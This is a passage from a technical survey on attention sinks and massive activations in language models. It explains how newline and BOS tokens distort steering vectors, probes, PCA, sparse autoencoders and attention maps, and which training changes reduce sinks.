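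*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counted tokens in the same chat responses with three tokenizers, and its vocabulary lists show how common this merging is. The newline was the most frequent token with Mistral's tokenizer but came fourteenth with Llama 3's, behind a token that combines a full stop and a newline. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also have frequent tokens for a full stop or colon followed by two newlines.

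Adding a newline to a prompt that ends with a full stop makes the prompt one token longer in Llama 2. In Llama 3, a token that combines the full stop and newline usually replaces the full stop token, so the last token changes but the length doesn't. A search for the single-newline token would miss this change. The combined token also has its own embedding, so it may not behave like either of its parts.

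Llama 2's tokenizer normally puts a space marker in front of the text, so a string that begins with a newline produces the space marker first and the newline second. Without BOS, the space marker would be the first token and the newline the first delimiter, so both should have massive activations. Putting the newline in first position requires passing the token IDs directly.

Software can also add tokens that don't appear in the string. According to the notes in *HookedTransformer.py* (2026), TransformerLens, a Python library for reading and changing a model's internal values, puts BOS in front of strings by default, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. It corrects for tokenizers that add BOS themselves. But if the string already contains BOS, for example from a chat template, the model may receive two copies.

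Two BOS tokens at the start of a prompt should have identical hidden states, because the second can attend only to itself and an identical token. Kiya and colleagues found massive activations on repeated initial tokens in several models. The second BOS could therefore look like an additional sink that the newline didn't cause.

Padding can also obscure which token is first. To process texts of different lengths together, software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, sometimes on the left. TransformerLens masks these tokens so that the others can't attend to them. The first real token then attends only to itself and should become the sink, even if its position in the array is 7 or 20. Without the mask, the first padding token attends only to itself instead. "Position zero" should therefore mean the first unmasked token, not the first column of the array.

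### Newlines in chat templates

Chat models receive messages in a fixed format, called a chat template, which can add newlines that the user never typed.

| Model | Start of the input | Newlines from the template | Last token before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | BOS | None without a system prompt; otherwise around the system prompt | End of the instruction marker |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | BOS | None without a system prompt; otherwise a blank line between it and the user's message | End of the instruction marker |
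| Llama 3 Instruct | BOS | Double newline after each header naming the speaker | Double newline |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | Marker that opens a turn | Single newline after each speaker's name and after each completed turn | Single newline |

(A system prompt contains general instructions that apply to the whole conversation.)

In Llama 2 7B Chat, whether a stray newline matters depends on whether there is a system prompt. The template puts a newline between the marker that opens the system prompt and the prompt's text. This newline should be the first delimiter and therefore the sink, in which case later newlines and full stops shouldn't matter. Without a system prompt, the first full stop or newline in the user's message should become the sink. So two experiments with the same user message can have sinks in different places if only one uses a system prompt.

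The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 templates end with a newline just before the model starts its reply. In Llama 2 7B, a newline in that position would be a sink if no delimiter came before it. The available evidence suggests that it isn't a sink in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen models are less predictable because newlines can become secondary sinks in their middle layers, and no measurement so far covers the template's final newline.

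### Checking a prompt

Printing the tokens shows what the tokenizer did, and the length of each token's hidden state, its norm, shows whether the newline has massive activations. With TransformerLens, the following code does both for Llama 2 7B:

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing(
    "meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf")

for text in ["Anna bakes fresh bread every Sunday",
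             "Anna bakes fresh\nbread every Sunday"]:
    print(model.to_str_tokens(text))
    _, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
    h = cache["resid_post", 15][0].float()
    print(h.norm(dim=-1))
```

The library counts layers from 0, so layer 15 is the sixteenth, in the middle of the network. Some tools print a newline as "Ċ" because GPT-2-style tokenizers replace invisible characters with printable ones, as *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) explains. A plot of the norms is easiest to read on a logarithmic scale.

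The original sentence should have one very high norm, at BOS, and the version with the newline should have two. An ordinary token whose coordinates have a root mean square of 0.4 has a norm of about 26. The massive-activation tokens in the earlier Llama 2 7B example had norms of about 3,044 and 933, so even the smaller one would stand out. Checking coordinates 1415 and 2533 in `h` can confirm whether a high norm comes from massive activations.

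A third version with a comma instead of the newline is a useful control. Like the newline, the comma adds a token and shifts the rest of the sentence, but commas aren't among the known sinks in Llama 2 7B. If the comma has the same effect, the cause isn't specific to newlines.

Other models may need a different layer or number format. Owen and colleagues found that the largest activations in Gemma 2 2B and several Gemma 3 models keep growing through the layers, so looking at one middle layer can be misleading. Gemma 3's activations can also exceed the range of 16-bit floating-point numbers (float16) and become infinite, so they ran these models in 32-bit precision. In Gemma 3 4B and 12B and in Falcon-7B, they found massive activations on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold", so a high norm near a newline doesn't prove that the newline caused it.

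The norm check also misses sinks that have no massive activations. For hybrid models, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* instead averages the attention that each token receives from later tokens, over all heads in the full-attention layers. It divides by the number of later tokens so that a newline near the end doesn't score lower just because fewer tokens follow it. This doesn't work for a newline at the very end, because no tokens follow it. The norm is the better test in that case, or one can add a few words after the newline and measure how much they attend to it.

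## How sinks distort probes, steering vectors and other analyses

Most methods for studying hidden states average them, compare them or fit a simple model to them. A single token with values in the hundreds or thousands can dominate any of these calculations. In Llama 2 7B, punctuation can trigger such values, so two texts that differ only in punctuation can appear to differ in meaning.

### Averaged activations and steering vectors

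A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse a request. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarizes the common ways of finding one. The simplest takes two sets of prompts that differ in one concept and subtracts the average hidden state of one set from that of the other:

d = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

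While the model generates text, steering adds αd to each hidden state h, where α sets the strength. The averages can cover one token per prompt, often the last, or all of the prompt's tokens, as in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

Averaging over all tokens is risky if only one set has an extra sink. Suppose every prompt has 20 tokens, and each prompt in one set contains a full stop while the other set has no delimiters. In Llama 2 7B, the full stop adds a sink, which had values of 802 and 477 in the earlier example. Suppose also that the concept itself changes the average by 0.2 in every coordinate.

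| Source of the difference | Size | Length | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sink | About 40 and 24 in two coordinates | 47 | 93% |
| Concept | 0.2 in each of 4,096 coordinates | 13 | 7% |

These figures are illustrative and don't come from real steering vectors. The resulting vector would have a cosine of only 0.26 with the concept's direction. Adding more prompts wouldn't help, because the full stop shifts the average in the same direction every time. If only half the prompts in the first set had a full stop, formatting would still make up 77% of the squared difference. If one in ten had one, it would make up 12%.

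A difference in prompt length can cause a similar distortion without any extra sink. The first token's massive activations have a combined norm of about 3,044, so they contribute 152 to the average of a 20-token prompt but 138 to that of a 22-token prompt. The difference of 14 is slightly larger than the concept's 13.

Adding the contaminated vector to the model would also change how later blocks process every token. With α = 1 and no overlap between the vectors, the length of an ordinary hidden state would grow from about 26 to about 55, with most of the new length in the two massive-activation dimensions. RMSNorm would then shrink the token's original content by more than half. The steered model might behave oddly because all of its tokens had started to resemble a sink, rather than because of the concept.

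*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* avoids most of this problem by comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version on identical prompts. The sinks cancel if fine-tuning doesn't change their size, but a 5% change in the first token's massive activations would add about 8 to the difference between two 20-token averages.

Reading only the last token avoids the first token's sink, but it increases the distortion from a final delimiter that acts as a sink. If the texts in one set end with such a full stop and those in the other end with an ordinary word, the two values of 802 and 477 enter the difference at full size instead of being divided by 20. Formatting then accounts for more than 99.9% of the squared difference.

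### Which token to read

The choice of token can decide whether steering works, even when both sets of prompts have the same formatting. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and put an instruction before half of them, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. They looked for a direction that separated the two halves at one of the last four tokens, which were the same in every prompt.

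| Token read | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the header | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Newline | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

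The percentages are the share of concepts that the model could be steered towards. A researcher who read only the newline would conclude that the model can't be steered towards most fears, although the marker three tokens earlier works for about three quarters of them. The method in the last row picks, in each layer, the token that attends most to the added instruction.

Davarmanesh and colleagues don't attribute these differences to sinks, and sinks aren't the obvious explanation. All prompts end with the same four tokens, and the evidence so far suggests that a newline isn't a sink in Llama 3.1 8B. The 96.9% success rate for moods also suggests that this newline holds a lot of information about the instruction. A failure at a newline may therefore have a cause other than a sink.

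*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes computing a candidate steering vector for every layer and token position, then choosing among them. This may avoid the positions that sinks distort most, if the choice is based on the model's behavior and not on which vector has the largest norm.

Researchers also sometimes want a vector for a token without any context. Giving the model only that token works poorly because the token then comes first. In the vocabulary test described earlier, 99.65% of Llama 2 7B's tokens had massive activations in first position, so this method would produce nearly the same direction for almost the whole vocabulary. Placing BOS before the token and reading the second position works much better. In GPT-2 and Gemma models, a word's hidden states in real texts are closer to those of an unrelated random token after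 BOS than to those of the word itself in first position.

### Cosine similarity

Researches use cosine similarity to judge whether two hidden states, or the averages of two texts, represent similar things. Two tokens with massive activations have a similarity close to 1 whatever the words are. Averages have the same problem if they include the first token, which has massive activations in every text. In the 20-token example, that token contributes a vector of length 152 to each average, while the ordinary tokens together contribute at most about 26. Even if the ordinary parts of two texts were perpendicular, their averages would have a cosine of about 0.97, so the scores for unrelated and identical texts would differ by only about 0.03.

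Researchers knew that a few coordinates can dominate similarity before the term "massive activation" existed. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia texts in GPT-2, BERT and two other models. They removed the coordinates that contributed most to the average similarity and checked how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. After they removed three of 768 coordinates in GPT-2's last layer, the new similarities explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. In layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained about 5% of the variance after they removed a single coordinate.

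The coordinates that dominated similarity didn't dominate the models' predictions to the same degree, so cosine similarity was a poor guide to what the models used. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that these coordinates correlated strongly with position and punctuation. In texts of 128 tokens, only about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token, so much of the result probably comes from outlier features, which are fairly large at many tokens. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the general problem than for massive activations in particular.

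To correct for this, they standardized each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The similarities then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. In 2026, Adler and colleagues subtracted the mean before computing any of their measures, as a similar precaution. They also found that leaving out the unusual dimensions improved their predictions of how hidden states change between layers.

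### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction, and so on. Researchers use it to plot hidden states in two or three dimensions and to look for directions that represent concepts. Because PCA uses squared distances from the mean, one token with an extreme hidden state can determine the first component.

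Queipo-de-Llano et al. prove a simple bound for this. Let M be the squared length of the massive-activation token and R the sum of the squared lengths of all other tokens. Before centring, the main direction accounts for at least

M / (M + R)

of the total squared length, and for more if the other tokens partly point the same way. For the Llama 2 7B magnitudes used here, one first token among 127 ordinary tokens gives 99.1%. The bound also affects entropy measures of how many directions the hidden states use. In Llama 3 8B, such a measure fell to 0.02 bits in the middle layers. When Queipo-de-Llano et al. removed the first layer's feed-forward output at BOS alone, it stayed at about 0.5 bits. They interpret the drop as real compression, but a measure that one token can change this much reveals little about the others.

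*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measures how much of the variance lies along the first component in the middle layers of several models, with and without the first position.

| Model | BOS | First component, all tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 98.2% | 91.3% |
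| Pythia-1.4B | No | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 8.8% | 8.7% |

Leaving out one token per text solves the problem in GPT-2 and in Llama 3.1 8B with BOS. It hardly helps in Pythia, Qwen2.5, or Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, so some later tokens must also have very large values there.

Gemma 2 2B has a dominant component only when the input includes BOS, which fits Owen and colleagues' finding that its massive activations depend on that token. Removing the first position lowers the component's share only to 66.7%, but removing all special tokens lowers it to 14.9%. Perhaps the results differ because padding had moved BOS out of the first column in many texts.

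PCA can also produce steering vectors. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* describes one method that takes the differences in activations between paired prompts, usually at the last token, and uses their first principal component as the concept's direction. If one pair in a hundred has a sink at the last token of only one prompt, that pair adds about 8,700 to the average squared difference in Llama 2 7B, while a concept difference of length 13 in the other pairs adds about 164 in total. A single badly formatted pair could therefore determine the direction.

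### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a property of the text from a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates. If it succeeds, researchers conclude that the hidden state contains information about the property. But a sink can make a probe succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose that in a set of short test sentences, only the true ones end with a full stop. In Llama 2 7B, one massive-activation dimension at the last token could separate the true sentences from the false ones perfectly, without containing any information about truth.

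Delisle and Tan found a milder case in Llama 3.1 8B. They predicted several quantities from the first principal component alone, from the rest of the hidden state, and from the full hidden state. The table gives R², the share of variance predicted on new data.

| Quantity | First component only | Everything else | Full hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the next token | 0.319 | 0.192 | 0.551 |
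| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.024 | 0.780 | 0.624 |
| Position in the text | 0.167 | 0.739 | 0.949 |
| Frequency of the token | 0.014 | 0.919 | 0.933 |

When BOS is included, the first component in this model mostly separates BOS from all other tokens. This component predicts surprise better than the thousands of other directions combined, probably because the first word after BOS is hard to predict. Much of the probe's R² of 0.551 comes from detecting where the text starts rather than from a detailed representation of surprise. But including this component makes predictions of uncertainty worse.

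### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each of a model's hidden states from a few directions, called features, drawn from a large collection. Researchers hope that each feature represents something meaningful. They usually judge the autoencoder by the share of variance it reproduces and a feature by how much the model's predictions worsen without it, but massive activations distort both measures.

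If the first principal component contains a share w₁ of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

(error on everything else) / (reported error) ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

where both errors are shares of the relevant variance. With w₁ = 0.97, the reported error is about 33 times too low as a measure of everything else. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5 7B that reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

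Sinks distort feature rankings for a different reason. An autoencoder can rebuild one dominant direction with a single feature, or with many features that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Common training methods that limit only the number of active features don't favor any one of these solutions, so each training run finds a different one. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, which makes the feature look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In Llama 3.1 8B, 62 such features were active almost only at BOS.

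To fix this, Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training and added it back to the autoencoder's output. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. They also edited five of the top 50 features to try to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". This never worked in Pythia-1.4B with the ordinary ranking. It worked 37.5% of the time with the new autoencoder, and 31.9% of the time when they kept the old one but excluded features aligned with the first component. In Gemma 2 2B, where the component is weaker, every method worked 64% to 65% of the time.

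The single-token problem affects autoencoders too. Some include a table with one vector for each vocabulary item, so they don't have to learn what each token looks like without context. For GPT-2, every table built from two-token inputs gave lower reconstruction error than a table built from tokens in first position.

### How published autoencoders handle sinks

Several groups have published large suites of trained autoencoders, and most of them keep sinks out of the training data. Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024) excludes BOS, end-of-sequence (EOS) and padding tokens from training. *Llama Scope* (2024) puts BOS before every document so that the model runs normally, then discards the hidden states of BOS and EOS. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) instead subtracts the average of each hidden state's coordinates and then scales every hidden state to the same length.

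Delisle and Tan compared the reported error of these suites with the error outside the first component. If the ratio of the two is near 1, massive activations don't hide much of the error.

| Suite | Model tested | Treatment in training | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Leaves out BOS, EOS and padding | 1.05 |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | Leaves out BOS and EOS | 1.02 |
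| OpenAI | GPT-2 | Scales every vector to length 1 | 1.03 |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | Gemma 3 1B | Leaves out BOS, EOS and padding | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope | Qwen3 8B | Leaves out extremely long vectors | 98.8 on all tokens |

For Qwen Scope, the ratio falls to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers if the test also leaves out the extremely long vectors. Its developers didn't publish their cutoff, but cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all gave the same result in those layers, each removing about 0.8% of the tokens.

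Excluding special tokens isn't enough if ordinary tokens can also have massive activations. This may be why the ratio remains at 2.1 for Gemma 3 1B, since Owen and colleagues found massive activations on ordinary words in larger Gemma 3 models. Splitting the training text into pieces can cause the same problem. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) excludes special tokens but joins texts together and divides them into pieces of 2,048 tokens. A piece usually starts in the middle of a text, so its first token is an ordinary one, which the filter keeps even if it has a massive activation.

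### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much attention each token gives to each earlier token. If a head puts 80% of its attention on BOS, the map shows one bright column that makes differences between the other tokens hard to see. The column also exaggerates the influence of BOS, because a head's output depends on the tokens' value vectors as well as the attention they receive. If the BOS value vector had length 0.1 and the others had length 1, BOS would contribute at most 0.08 to the length of the output, while the other tokens together could contribute up to 0.20.

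Researchers can remove the sink's column from an attention map and rescale the rest so that the shares add up to 1 again. If the sink had 80% of the attention, a word with 10% then gets 50%. This helps show what the head selects from the text, but it hides how active the head is. A head that gives the sink 99% of its attention can produce the same rescaled map as one that gives it 20%, although it gives the text 80 times less attention, so it is worth reporting the sink's share next to the rescaled map.

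The first position can also hide a circuit completely. In induction, a common form of copying, a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B after a later A. This needs one head that looks back at the previous token and another that uses this information to find B. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, a blog post, tests induction on a small model with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. When the text began with BOS, followed by A and B, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055. When A came first, the probability was 0.0000072, more than 7,000 times lower.

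The post suggests that the model fails without BOS because its training texts started with it. The model can't have the massive activations that a feed-forward block usually produces, so this result is about the first position in general. Someone who left out BOS could easily conclude that a model has no induction circuit.

### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to find which positions affect a prediction. Researchers might run "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copy one token's state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

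An extra newline in one prompt can distort activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. The newline shifts all later tokens by one position, so copying by position number pairs different words. It may also pair a sink with an ordinary token. Replacing the sink's hidden state with the ordinary one removes the sink, and the resulting damage would make that position look essential for the answer. Copying in the other direction adds a sink where the model had none.

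Ablation replaces a part of the hidden state with a neutral value, such as zero or an average. The choice of average matters a great deal for massive activations. Delisle and Tan replaced the first principal component in the middle layer either with its average over all tokens or with its average at the same position. The following perplexities are calculated from their losses:

| Model | Intact | Average over all tokens | Average at the same position | Random direction replaced |
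|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50.9 | 113 | 51.1 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5 | 100 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.2 | 4,640 | 84.5 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average, and the result can depend on which average is used. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the output of the component that produces the sink's massive activations with its average over all tokens removes those activations from BOS and adds a small part of them to every other token. Using the average at the same position instead leaves both BOS and perplexity almost unchanged. The component therefore seems either essential or irrelevant depending on the baseline. The position average works less well in Qwen2.5 7B, probably because that model's massive activations don't always occur at the same positions.

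Restoring the component later in the network doesn't undo the damage of removing it. When Delisle and Tan removed its direction from the output of the feed-forward block in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose to about 55,000. Putting the original component back in the middle layer lowered perplexity only to about 50,000, because the layers in between had already run without a working sink. This is further evidence that the massive activations in this model arise in layer 2.

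### Remedies and their costs

**Adding BOS** puts the main sink at a fixed position, where it can be excluded from the analysis. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first principal component explains 2.9% of the variance when this is done and 91.3% when it isn't. Adding BOS doesn't remove delimiter sinks in Llama 2 7B, and some models were trained without BOS. It also shifts every token by one position. TransformerLens adds BOS by default, but its notes recommend turning this off when tokenizing a fragment of a longer prompt, because adding BOS there causes many position errors.

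**Matching the formatting** is the safest choice for steering vectors and probes. The texts in both sets should have the same length, the same last token and the same delimiters in the same places. The sinks then mostly cancel, and the model runs as usual. However, researchers have to edit or discard natural texts, and matching is impossible when the concept is itself about format, such as code versus prose.

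**Leaving out sink tokens** works for averages, PCA and training autoencoders. In Llama 2 7B, a cutoff of ten times the median vector length would be about 260, which separates both sinks from the ordinary tokens. The tokens should be left out only after the model has run, because hiding them from its attention would change the other tokens' activations. The resulting tools may fail on the excluded tokens. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 autoencoder without long vectors, and it was slightly better than the standard one on ordinary tokens. But when they used its output for all tokens, the model's perplexity was 204, compared with 61 for the standard autoencoder.

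**Normalizing each hidden state** before averaging gives every token the same weight. In the steering example, the formatting's share of the squared difference would drop from 93% to about 1%. In Pythia-160M, the first component's share falls from 93% in the middle layers to 6% after the final normalization. OSU NLP Group's *bird mae debugging* fixed an autoencoder for a different kind of model by recording the model's activations after normalization, and recommends the same approach. But a normalized vector no longer has the scale of the residual stream, so a steering vector needs rescaling before use. Normalization also doesn't restore the content of a sink token, whose vector remains nearly constant.

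**Removing the massive-activation dimensions** discards only two of 4,096 coordinates in Llama 2 7B and would eliminate the extra 40 and 24 from the steering vector. However, the analyst must know which dimensions to remove, and ordinary tokens may use them too. Another option is to remove the first principal component, which Delisle and Tan found to be enough in Pythia-160M. Doing so raised the share of matching top features from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 components raised it to at most 90%. Either method works for analysing stored hidden states, but applying it inside the running model can ruin the predictions (see the ablation results).

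### Newlines that carry information

In some tasks the relevant information is at the newline, so deleting every newline from an analysis would remove it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break in fixed-width text. They replaced the line breaks in prose with new ones at widths of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted most breaks correctly.

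To do this, the model needs both the line width and the number of characters so far in the current line. Newline tokens carry features for the width of the line they end. Certain attention heads compare this width with the current character count, and attend strongly to the newline when the line is almost full. A researcher who excluded the hidden states at newlines would miss the line width used in this comparison.

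Heads in the first layer also use the previous newline to estimate how many characters the current line has so far. Such a head attends to the newline for a certain number of tokens after the line break, then spreads its attention over the text. Gurnee and colleagues call this newline an "attention sink", but its role differs from that of BOS in a dormant head, because the head uses the amount of attention on the newline to estimate how far the line has progressed.

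An attention plot alone can't show whether a newline has massive activations, so it is safer to exclude tokens by the norm of their hidden states than by token type. In Llama 2 7B, a norm cutoff would remove the first newline if it acts as a sink and keep the later ones.

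## Training and architecture changes that remove sinks or massive activations

Researchers have found several ways to train models with few attention sinks or much smaller massive activations, usually with little loss in performance. The most effective methods reduce both by letting an attention head's output shrink towards zero without a sink. Changes to normalization mainly reduce massive activations and leave the sinks in place. A main aim of this work is to avoid the rounding errors that massive activations cause in quantized (low-precision) models.

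### A learned key and value in each head

A sink gives each head a nearly constant key and a short value vector. A model can also learn these directly, without using a token of the text. With an extra learned key k′ and value v′, and s′ᵢ = qᵢ · k′ / √d_head as the extra key's logit, a head's output becomes

oᵢ = (exp(s′ᵢ) v′ + Σⱼ≤ᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ) vⱼ) / (exp(s′ᵢ) + Σⱼ≤ᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ))

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" (2024) compares three versions of GPT-2 trained from scratch: the standard model, one with a learned token at the start of every text, and one with an extra learned key and value in each attention head. All three performed equally well. Massive activations disappeared only in the third version, where the largest activations grew gradually from layer to layer.

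Gu and colleagues made a similar comparison with their 60-million-parameter models and also tested the key and the value separately.

| Addition to the model | Sink ratio, added key or token | Sink ratio, first token of the text | Massive activations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | Yes | 3.73 |
| Learned token before the text | 74.1% | 0.0% | Yes, on the learned token | 3.72 |
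| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.0% | No | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | No | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | Yes | 3.73 |

Adding a learned key removes the massive activations but only moves the sink to that key. Far more heads have a sink on the added key than had one on the first token before the change. The advantage is that the sink no longer falls on a token whose hidden state researchers might want to study.

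The learned token attracts about as much attention as the learned key, but it still has massive activations, probably because the layers must turn its single embedding into a suitable key for every head. With the learned key, each head already has a suitable key.

Gu and colleagues also fixed the extra value at a nonzero vector. When its length was 1, 70.0% of heads had a sink on the extra key. This fell to 44.4% at length 5 and 1.5% at length 20, while the sink ratio of the first token rose to 25.9%. Massive activations also returned, but the loss hardly changed. This is good evidence for the off-switch account, since the models stopped using the extra key once attending to it added something unwanted to the output.

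### An extra term in the softmax

A simpler design keeps the extra value at zero and replaces the extra key's logit with a single learned number b for each head:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(sᵢₘ))

The head's attention to the text no longer has to add up to 1. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Miller, which adds 1 to the denominator (the case b = 0).

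Although b is the same for every text, the amount of attention it absorbs is not. If Sᵢ is the sum of the exponentials over the text, the text receives a total share of

Sᵢ / (Sᵢ + eᵇ) = σ(ln Sᵢ − b)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function. With 100 tokens at a logit of −4, Sᵢ is 1.83. The text then receives 65% of the attention if b = 0 and 20% if b = 2. If a token with a logit of 6 joins them, the text receives 98% even with b = 2. The extra term therefore works like a gate that opens when the query finds a good match.

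Wang trained models with 10 million to 350 million parameters and found that a learned b lowered the loss by 0.0185 in the smallest models (about 1.8% lower perplexity) and by 0.0052 at 124 million parameters (about 0.5%). At 350 million parameters the loss fell by 0.0103, but the standard error was 0.0084, so the true improvement could easily be much smaller.

Wang reports that mechanisms controlled by the query remove the sink, and counts a learned b among the mechanisms that let a head output nothing. GPT-OSS uses a learned b in each head, but Yang and Song measured a sink on its first token. Both findings can be true, because a learned b makes the sink less necessary but the formula still allows one. Some heads may also still benefit from a sink because the first token's logit can vary with the query, while b can't.

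### Attention without normalization

Removing the fixed total altogether has a clearer effect. In sigmoid attention, each token's weight depends only on its own logit:

oᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ σ(sᵢⱼ) vⱼ

A head can now reduce its output by lowering all of its logits. For 100 tokens with logits of −4, the weights add up to 1.8, and with logits of −8 they add up to 0.03. Under softmax, the total would be 1 in both cases.

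| Weight before any normalization | Divided by the total | Sink ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| ELU + 1 | No | 0.8% | 3.69 |

(ELU + 1 equals eᶻ for negative inputs and z + 1 for positive ones. To calculate a sink ratio for the models without normalization, Gu and colleagues divided the weights by their total after training.)

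Comparing the second and third rows shows that normalization causes the sinks. Sigmoid attention has almost none, but they return when the weights have to add up to 1. Massive activations are also absent without normalization. Gu and colleagues confirmed both results at 1 billion parameters, where the sink ratio fell from 45.1% to 2.5%. The loss at that size was slightly worse (3.10 instead of 3.07, or about 3% higher perplexity), so the small models' advantage may not carry over to large ones.

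Softmax may not be the only cause of sink-like patterns. Mamba models update a running state instead of using softmax attention, but their output can be rewritten as a weighted sum over earlier tokens. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, did this for Falcon-Mamba-7B and found that the weights, which can be negative and have no fixed total, concentrate more and more on the first token in deeper layers. They attribute this to later tokens' hidden states converging towards the first token's direction or its opposite, and they prove this convergence for a simplified model. This mechanism differs from the one in softmax attention, where a head's weights must sum to one and the excess goes to the sink token.

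### Gates on the output and on the values

A gate multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, put one on the output of each attention head:

oᵢ′ = oᵢ ⊙ σ(W_g xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current token's normalized hidden state, from which the query is also computed, and W_g is a learned matrix. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

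Qiu and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared more than 30 variants. The results below are for 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models trained on 400 billion tokens. The figures for largest activation are averages over layers.

| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
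| On the output, one value per coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, independent of the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, always at least 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

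Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested output gates in their 7-billion-parameter models and varied the information from which the model computes the gate:

| Gate computed from | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Current hidden state, per coordinate | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Current hidden state, per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Current hidden state, one gate for all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
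| Nothing (learned constant), per coordinate | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Position | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| Token embedding | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

Both studies find that gating removes most sinks only if each head has its own gate and that gate responds to the current context. A constant gate multiplies a head's output by the same factor whether or not that output is useful. A gate based on the token's embedding can differ between "the" and "Paris" but is the same for every use of "Paris". A gate shared by all heads can't silence one head while leaving another active.

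A gate on the value vectors has a different effect because it depends on the token being read, not on the token that is reading. If token j has gate gⱼ, Wang shows that the head's output is

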